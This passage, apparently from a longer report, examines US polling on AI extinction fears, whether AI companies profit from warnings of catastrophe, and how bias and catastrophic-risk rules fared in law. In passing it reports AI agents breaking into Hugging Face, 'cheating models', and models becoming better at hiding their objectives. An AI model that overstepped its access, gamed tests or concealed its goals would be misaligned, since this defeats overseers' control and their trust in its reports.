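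That rise may be due to chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and the change between two polls is less certain than either result. If August's margin was also 3 points, the margin on the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is larger than the rise.

Other polls show that much of the concern predates the resignation. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported in May that 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the share who thought so at 71 percent in May 2026, higher than AP-NORC's 64 percent after the resignation. The pollsters asked their questions in different ways, so the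 apparent fall isn't reliable, but the polls show no sudden rise.

Attitudes toward AI had also been worsening for months. Gallup and Bentley University found in July 2026 that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier (reported by Semafor). According to Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 percent in April 2025 to 64 percent in March 2026. Over this period, people argued about jobs, electricity bills and data centres, which they could worry about without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

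Fear of extinction could still have grown in September. Someone who already expected AI to do more harm than good because she worried about her job would give Quinnipiac the same answer after she began to worry about human survival. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025 put fear of AI destroying humanity at 53 percent, ten points below Politico's figure, but the two polls used different questions and answer options and were taken almost a year apart.

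Even if the polls showed a clear rise, Coxon's resignation would not be the only likely cause. OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned days before the resignation that the world was unprepared, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had petitioned in July for a way to slow development. Lange reports that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news, but that figure refers to AI companies' calls for a slowdown, not to the resignation. The polls suggest that the episode drew enormous attention to a danger many Americans already accepted, but did not noticeably change their overall opinion of AI.

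These results also only partly support Trippenbach and colleagues' prediction. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

### Liberals and conservatives

A larger but slower change in opinion occurred almost entirely among liberals. The share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it went from 45 percent to 44 percent.

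Two polls three years apart can't show when the change happened, so they aren't evidence about September 2026 either. In YouGov's survey of February and March, before the resignation, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to be concerned that technology would end the human race, by 46 percent to 37.

President Trump may be part of the explanation. He favours fast development and has dismissed warnings of extinction, and people often take cues from politicians they like or dislike. But conservatives' concern hardly changed, and it should have fallen if they were following him. Liberals may have come to distrust AI because they distrust the companies or the president who supports them. Different people may also call themselves liberal now than in 2023.

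The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The gap was wider on how serious AI's risks were. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called them very serious in a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were also more likely to think competing with China was important. Many Republicans seem to accept that the danger exists but give it less weight against other aims.

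### Where bias ranks

These polls barely cover bias, the subject that did most to make AI's present harms widely known. It was not among the six themes in the MaxDiff test. Trippenbach and colleagues mention it only to say that stories of AI bias may seem abstract and remote from daily life, a claim their test did not examine. The closest theme, inequality, did poorly overall but was the favourite of people aged 25 to 34. The government priorities that Ortutay and Sanders report include workers, the environment, innovation and China, but not discrimination.

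Privacy and jobs rank high among public concerns in polls. In a Fox News poll of April 2026, 63 percent of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56 percent thought it hurt job creation (Balara, 2026). YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 people, covered technology in general. More than four in five were concerned about misinformation and about privacy, and 79 percent were concerned about children's development. Far fewer, 41 percent, were concerned about human extinction than about these present harms.

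Present harms as a group worry more people than extinction does, but bias has no consistent rank among them. Bias may have dropped down the list as people began to use chatbots themselves, or pollsters may have stopped asking about it. A national ranking would also be a poor guide to how much bias matters. If biased hiring software harms one applicant in twenty, it could be the most serious AI problem in those people's lives and still rank near the bottom of a national poll. *Gender Shades* reported failures that averages had hidden in the same way.

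### From worry to votes

In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48 percent wanted a pause. So at least 15 percent of respondents saw the risk but did not choose a pause. Some may think a pause is impossible, or fear that China would ignore it. Others may have agreed that a risk exists without giving it much thought, since ticking a box is easy.

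People's behaviour is even less consistent with their worries. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, is deeply concerned about what AI does to children but regularly uses it to write assignments. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 68 percent of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45 percent in late 2024. Using AI while worrying about it isn't necessarily hypocritical, because one person giving it up wouldn't slow its development.

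Political scientists use "salience" to mean how important an issue is to people compared with others. In Seismic's survey of five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A voter who fears AI but fears war more may choose a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI.

Voters also need a candidate who would do something different. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, Ortutay and Sanders report, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party would handle it better. Voters already trusted neither party on AI in the spring, according to an NBC News poll described by The Washington Times (2026), and 57 percent thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

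Even if most voters see the risk from AI, it may decide few votes. Suppose 63 percent of voters see the risk, a tenth of them consider it one of their main issues, and half of that tenth see a real difference between the candidates on it. AI could then decide the votes of about 3 percent of the electorate, which is enough to matter in a close race.

Some people don't think anyone can do anything about AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*. He was worried about both his job and killer robots, and he said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A message that frightened him more would not help unless it also gave him something to do.

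The low priority voters give AI can change suddenly, though. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American political magazine, one participant feared that only a crisis would make AI important to voters. Another pointed to abortion. Most Americans opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, but polls did not show how badly its end would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. Polls on whether people think AI is dangerous may likewise not predict what those people would do after an AI system had hurt someone they knew.

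## Do warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies?

Many critics agree with the 26 percent of Americans who told Politico that AI leaders' extinction warnings are marketing. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". In Prospect, Ball argues that the public has let the AI industry "set the terms of debate". He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things most people can't comprehend. On this view, AI leaders who warn about their technology are also boasting, because the warning implies that only a genius could build something so dangerous.

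Some critics, like Gebru and her co-authors, think the warnings also help companies by shifting blame from them to their products. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. If AI could kill everyone, governments might let only a few large companies build it.

These accusations often combine three separate claims: that companies warn of catastrophe in order to profit, that they do profit, and that the warnings are therefore false.

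### Useful warnings can be true

A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, and houses still burn down. A company's interest in a warning is a reason to give its word less weight, and a simple formula shows how much less:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real) / (chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. If companies would be equally likely to issue warnings whether or not the danger was real, because warnings help sales, a warning isn't evidence of danger and the reader should stay at 5 percent. If they would warn 90 percent of the time if the danger was real and 60 percent of the time if it was not, a warning should move the reader to about 7 percent.

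A warning should lower the estimated risk only if companies are more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones. This is possible, since tobacco companies kept quiet about a danger they knew to be real, and an AI company might likewise advertise a remote danger while hiding an immediate one. But anyone who believes this needs evidence that AI companies behave this way, not just that they profit from warnings.

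### What the companies intended

The best evidence against a deliberate scheme is that some company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, discussed the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said in an interview that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

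Careful critics mostly accept that the fear is sincere. Ball says the industry's leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf's evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares in Anthropic to the public.

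That is a stronger criticism than the accusation that the warnings are a plot. People who expected AI to be enormously powerful were more likely than others to found AI companies, so it isn't surprising that some founders have been afraid for years. But a sincere founder can still choose when to publish a warning, and can prefer remedies that cost the company little.

### Investors and recruits

Anthropic's filing to go public, released on 26 October 2026, is a useful test because its purpose was to sell shares. In it, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's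 filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

The length of the risk section proves little, because companies list every danger they can think of so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. A quantum computing company's filing had 50,400 words on risks. The tone is more informative. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who takes extinction seriously, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, mostly treated misalignment as an ordinary problem, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. If Anthropic's managers thought such statements attracted investors, they had good reason to feature them in the filing.

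The warnings did not scare investors away either. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and they opened 34 percent higher on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The company's rapidly growing revenue may have attracted buyers, and they may have ignored the pages about extinction.

Eleven days later, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive called for slower development and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Someone who thinks caution sells could hardly ask for a better example, but the essay had a lot of competition:

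- Rumours were circulating that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026).
- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.
- The shares had fallen below $83 the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions this alongside the view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company.
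- They had already risen 11 percent on the Friday before the essay, and the Nasdaq index gained 1.45 percent on the day itself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

Minute-by-minute prices wouldn't help much. The essay appeared before trading began, and 金融界 was already reporting the rumours 17 minutes after the opening.

Professional investors see both costs and benefits. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that AI systems acting on their own could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and slower sales, but also that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September that fears about AI were designed to generate cybersecurity business, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He has also said that messages of doom discourage investment,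 as DigiconAsia reports. Both could be true if warnings help the company that issues them and hurt the rest of the industry. Huang has his own interest, since Nvidia sells more chips if AI grows faster.

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from Amodei, who writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Rivals then take an interest in the practice, which is how he hopes to start a "Race to the Top" on safety. Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, so a reputation for caution is worth a lot of money to Anthropic, regardless of its effect on the share price.

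### What they lobbied for

If companies warned of extinction to get rules that protect them from competitors, they should have welcomed California's SB 1047, the first serious bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Most small companies would have been exempt, though some feared that large ones would stop releasing models for others to build on.

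OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI systems, and had signed the extinction statement two weeks later. OpenAI now argued that Congress should make such rules, not California. Google also opposed the bill, as did Meta, whose chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had dismissed fears of extinction. Anthropic first asked Wiener to weaken the bill, partly so that the state could not sue before any harm occurred. After Wiener made changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

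This record is hard to reconcile with a joint plan to capture the regulators. It better fits the suspicion that some companies wanted a reputation for concern without the legal duties. OpenAI, which had warned of extinction, and Meta, whose chief scientist had mocked the idea, lobbied for the same result.

Election spending shows a similar pattern. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, opposes strict state laws and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. A rival network, Public First, favours regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to part of it in February 2026. Sledge (2026) tracked both networks for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, according to a summary of the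 figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York. Bores lost, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Large AI investors therefore paid for campaigns against the kind of rules that warnings of extinction are supposed to get them.

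Anthropic is the exception, and the charge of capture is most plausible there. Karpf says the plan in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), consists of "proposals that all benefit Anthropic". One is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic had already agreed to do, so a law requiring it would mainly burden Anthropic's rivals. Amodei also says that coordination would let the leading companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a limit on the pace of development would benefit whichever company is ahead.

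Karpf also doubts that the evaluators can be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments place those supervisors there. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that may soon apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

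Amodei's November proposals answer some of this. He wants a law to make the evaluators compulsory and says any federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company looking for convenient rules would normally want a weak national law that stopped states from going further. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats are about to take control of Congress and have promised to act. A company that expects regulation anyway has a good reason to help write it.

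### People with less to gain

People outside the AI companies give the same warning. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Academics can also gain grants and attention from an alarming subject, but they don't own the companies.

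Some people who warn of catastrophe have risked or given up money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic. Resignations are better evidence of sincerity than of danger, because the employees who saw no danger stayed and nobody interviewed them. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on modern AI, Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the risk, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

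### Everyone has an interest

Some major funders of the warnings have also invested in an AI company. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic too. Both could profit if fear of careless developers led customers to choose Anthropic as a careful one. But the institute's letter calling for a pause applied to Anthropic too. Foundations concerned about AI safety also fund journalism. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, has given money to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms. Readers of those reporters' articles should know about this funding, though it doesn't show that any article is wrong.

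Companies pay for work on present harms as well. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an institute on AI ethics. A company under investigation for what it does now might prefer funding a seminar on fairness to facing a regulator. The money can also come with limits. Gebru's departure from Google, for example, followed a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

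Critics of the industry sell books, newsletters and speeches. *The AI Con* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compete for some of the same readers, with titles designed to catch their attention. O'Neil founded a company that audits algorithms, so she earns money from the problem she describes. That doesn't mean biased algorithms are imaginary, and the same reasoning applies to Amodei's warnings. However, Anthropic's market value rose by $190 billion on the day of the November essay, which is more than all the critics will ever earn from their books.

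### How to tell a warning from an advertisement

A sincere company and a cynical one can publish the same essay, so the useful evidence is behaviour that a cynical company would consider too damaging to its business. The six-week delay is a modest example. Amodei calls it "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also went further than the October filing, which Mowshowitz read to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But Amodei announced the delay after the company had raised $81 billion from the share sale, so it couldn't have reduced that sum. Mowshowitz also found that the core of the business plan in the filing is using AI to improve AI, the process Amodei wants to limit.

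Researchers could also check whether each company tells the public, its investors, its customers and legislators the same thing about a given danger in the same month. A company that stresses extinction in interviews but plays it down to legislators drafting a liability law is probably managing its image. Internal documents would be stronger evidence. Lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to reveal what their executives knew, and similar records could show whether an AI company's marketing staff helped decide when it issued its warnings.

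Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Outside evaluators could publish what had improved by then. If they found too little improvement and Anthropic kept waiting while a rival took its customers, the delay would be hard to explain as advertising.

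## Which concerns reached law and public institutions

Companies lobby, but governments decide which concerns about AI become rules. A prime minister may give speeches about a concern without proposing anything, legislators may reject a bill, and officials may never enforce a law that passes. The distraction hypothesis looks stronger at some of these stages than at others.

### One week in 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed four discussions of risk. The first was about people misusing advanced AI to make biological weapons or attack computers, the second about unpredictable leaps in capability, and the third about loss of control. The fourth was about AI's effects on society, and bias was one topic alongside elections, crime, online safety and global inequality.

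Grunewald reasonably counted the first three as related to existential risk, but only one of the four was mainly about losing control of AI. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, is a danger now.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including Amnesty International and Mozilla, sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter coordinated in part by the TUC, a federation of British trade unions. They called the event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted it to address problems such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being profiled by a lender based on postcode. They also argued that solving such problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which is close to Christian's view that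 present and future risks are one problem.

Sunak thought nobody should lie awake worrying about extinction yet, but he defended his choice by pointing to how much harm such a disaster would do, Computer Weekly reported. Price's rule about grave dangers supports the same conclusion. The critics' complaint that the summit left them out was only partly right. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, one of the letter's signatories, took part on both days. In Kak (2023), *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, she warned government leaders and company executives about the power of a handful of firms.

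Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They called fairness, privacy and bias mitigation "critically important", but their agenda for future work covered only risks from the most capable models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

On 30 October, the day the critics published their letter, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, a president's instruction to government agencies, that covered both present-day bias and the risks of advanced systems. The definition of the most dangerous models in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) includes any that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception". Biden also gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail and parole, the uses ProPublica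 had investigated. He required other officials to write guidance on AI in hiring and tenant screening.

Biden's executive order included a long list of measures on discrimination, even though he issued it when talk of extinction was near its height. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis. But the measures on discrimination had less force than those on safety. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, whereas the part on discrimination consisted largely of reports and guidance, and Biden only "encouraged" two financial regulators to have lenders' models checked for bias.

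Bias needed new rules less urgently than loss of control did, because the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, both of which Biden cited, already banned discrimination, whether a person or a program made the decision. No similar law from the 1960s or 1970s covers a machine that escapes control. Counting only new AI laws therefore understates the legal protection against bias.

### The European Union's AI Act

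The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and aimed it mainly at uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Companies that supply AI for these "high-risk" uses must check their training data for bias, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. The Act also bans some practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and uses the rating to treat them worse in unrelated matters.

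After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties to the EU's AI Act for companies that make general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test for "systemic risks", reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory text lists both loss of control and harmful bias among these risks. The new duties did not replace the earlier ones, so the law's history up to 2024, when it entered into force, is further evidence against the claim that concern about advanced systems displaces concern about present-day bias.

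The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses were due a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. They would start as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states took up the proposal in 2026. The delay would mostly affect the part of the law that deals with bias, though the Commission did not argue that extinction mattered more. It said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business.

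### Where bias lost its place

After the Bletchley summit, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, ministers said it would explore everything from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

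The strongest evidence for the distraction hypothesis is that a public body with limited staff dropped bias and kept studying advanced systems, including the cheating models of 2026. But the timing doesn't fit the hypothesis, because public talk of extinction had faded by then. The new priorities also included fraud and images of child abuse, which are present harms. The government was choosing security over social questions, and it announced the change three days after US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

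Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending both its reporting duties for powerful models and its civil rights work. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

In March 2025 *Wired* reported a similar change at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. NIST had sent its research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Officials dropped safety along with fairness, which suggests they were not sacrificing fairness for safety. In June the government also removed the word "safety" from the name of NIST's AI safety institute.

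"Bias" stayed in federal policy, but with a different meaning. In July 2025 Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Allaham and his co-authors found that right-biased news outlets had used Google's pictures of the founding fathers in the same way.

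Trump had also weakened protection against the older kind of bias. In April he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a policy treats everyone alike on paper but disadvantages one group. Most of the cases that made algorithmic bias famous involve disparate impact, including the hospital software that never used race.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and suggested that the law could force models to produce false results.

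### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a law against AI discrimination on 17 May 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) described it as the most far-reaching AI regulation in the country. Developers of high-risk systems would have to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, according to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Companies that used the systems would have to review them for discrimination every year, tell people when AI was making an important decision and let them appeal.

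Colorado's House of Representatives passed the bill 41 to 22, largely along party lines. The Senate passed it 28 to 7, with six Republicans and one Democrat opposed (TSS Colorado, *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*). Governor Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill but worried that it would hold back an industry important to the state, and that different rules in every state would stifle innovation (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He wanted Congress to pass a single national law that would override state laws (Reason Foundation, *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*).

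Legislators put off the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. That April Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) described it as a contest between developers' freedom of speech and rules against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because companies would have to prevent unintended differences between groups, while some discrimination meant to promote diversity would be exempt. It also accused the state, in words that the law firm Proskauer quotes, of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.)

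The slogan has a serious argument behind it. Chouldechova considered separate cut-offs for Black and white defendants, which a court could call unequal treatment. But the argument does not apply to remedies like the hospital software's new target, which needed no rule about race.

Colorado repealed its best-known AI law before anyone had to comply with it. A federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

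The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers programs that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. For example, a landlord who uses a screening program must tell an applicant in advance. If the program leads to her being refused a flat, the landlord must explain in plain language within 30 days what part it played. She can correct a false eviction record, but she cannot demand a correction of the score itself. She can also ask for a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person who has the power to change the decision and does not simply accept the program's answer.

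These rights would have helped some of the people in O'Neil's book, who could not find out how a formula had rated them. But a rejected tenant can't tell from her own case whether the program rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. ProPublica and Obermeyer's team needed thousands of records to find such patterns. The 2024 law would have required companies to look for them every year, but the new one does not. The new law preserves the state's older laws against discrimination, under which both a program's developer and its user may be liable. It also voids most contracts that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

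Two of the best-known examples of algorithmic bias would probably fall largely outside the new law. Its list of covered decisions omits bail and sentencing, where judges used COMPAS. It also exempts hospitals and other health providers covered by federal privacy law from most of its duties, except in employment, though they must tell patients in a general notice that they use such technology.

Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

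Business groups still want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise was not binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations wanted stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing on 26 October. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit over the old law was still going on that month.

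Supporters of the replacement described it as a compromise. The Colorado House Democrats said a task force convened by the governor had sought a balance between businesses and consumers. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a supporter praised the bill for protecting consumers while "not being onerous on developers". Supporters' stated reasons concerned costs, transparency and fairness rather than the risk of human extinction.

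Legislators also remained interested in present harms. Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, lists other Colorado laws from the same session that protect children who talk to chatbots and restrict the use of AI in psychotherapy. Mills reports that since 1 October, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI was involved in large layoffs in the notices they file beforehand. Jobs and children were also the themes that did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. Legislators may have been responding to the same worries, though the test can't show that they were.

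### Laws on the most powerful models

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns.

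New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, the month Trump ordered the challenge to state AI laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the AI Law Tracker. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly audits from independent organisations. The same article wrongly describes the RAISE Act as a law about chatbots, which shows how easily readers can lose track of the danger a law is meant to prevent.

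State laws on catastrophic AI risk and on AI bias have had similar histories, although California and New York seemed to be gaining laws on catastrophe while Colorado was losing its law on bias.

| | Bias in Colorado | Catastrophic risk in California |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Safety plans, and lawsuits by the state over catastrophic harm |
| What happened | Delayed, blocked in court and repealed | Vetoed |
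| Replacement | Notices, corrections and human review | Published plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |

In both states, companies fought a law that made them responsible for preventing harm, and legislators settled for one that mainly makes them disclose their practices. SB 53 has fewer potential opponents than a bias law because its main duties apply only to a handful of very large AI developers. A bias law affects any employer, bank or landlord that uses the software it covers, and the Chamber of Commerce says it represents more than three million businesses.

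A state can have both kinds of law. Since January 2026, Illinois has also prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, so the pattern in Colorado does not hold in every state.

### Proposals after September 2026

Coxon's resignation brought the risk of extinction from AI more attention than ever, but by early December no government had responded with a ban. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain traits that might lead to superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for the subject. Reason reported in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that Casar has since made a narrower ban, covering only AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next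 Congress.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants other countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Bias is not one of them, although independent checks could include tests for it. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham has suggested a British AI law should wait for international principles.

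| Measure | Main concern | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Both | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Present harms | Enacted, but the Commission proposed a delay |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Both | Duties began in August 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Bias | Repealed without taking effect |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Automated decisions | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
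| California's SB 53 | Advanced systems | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Advanced systems | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced systems | Introduced, not passed |
| Manchester Compact | Advanced systems | Proposed |

### Why bias lost ground

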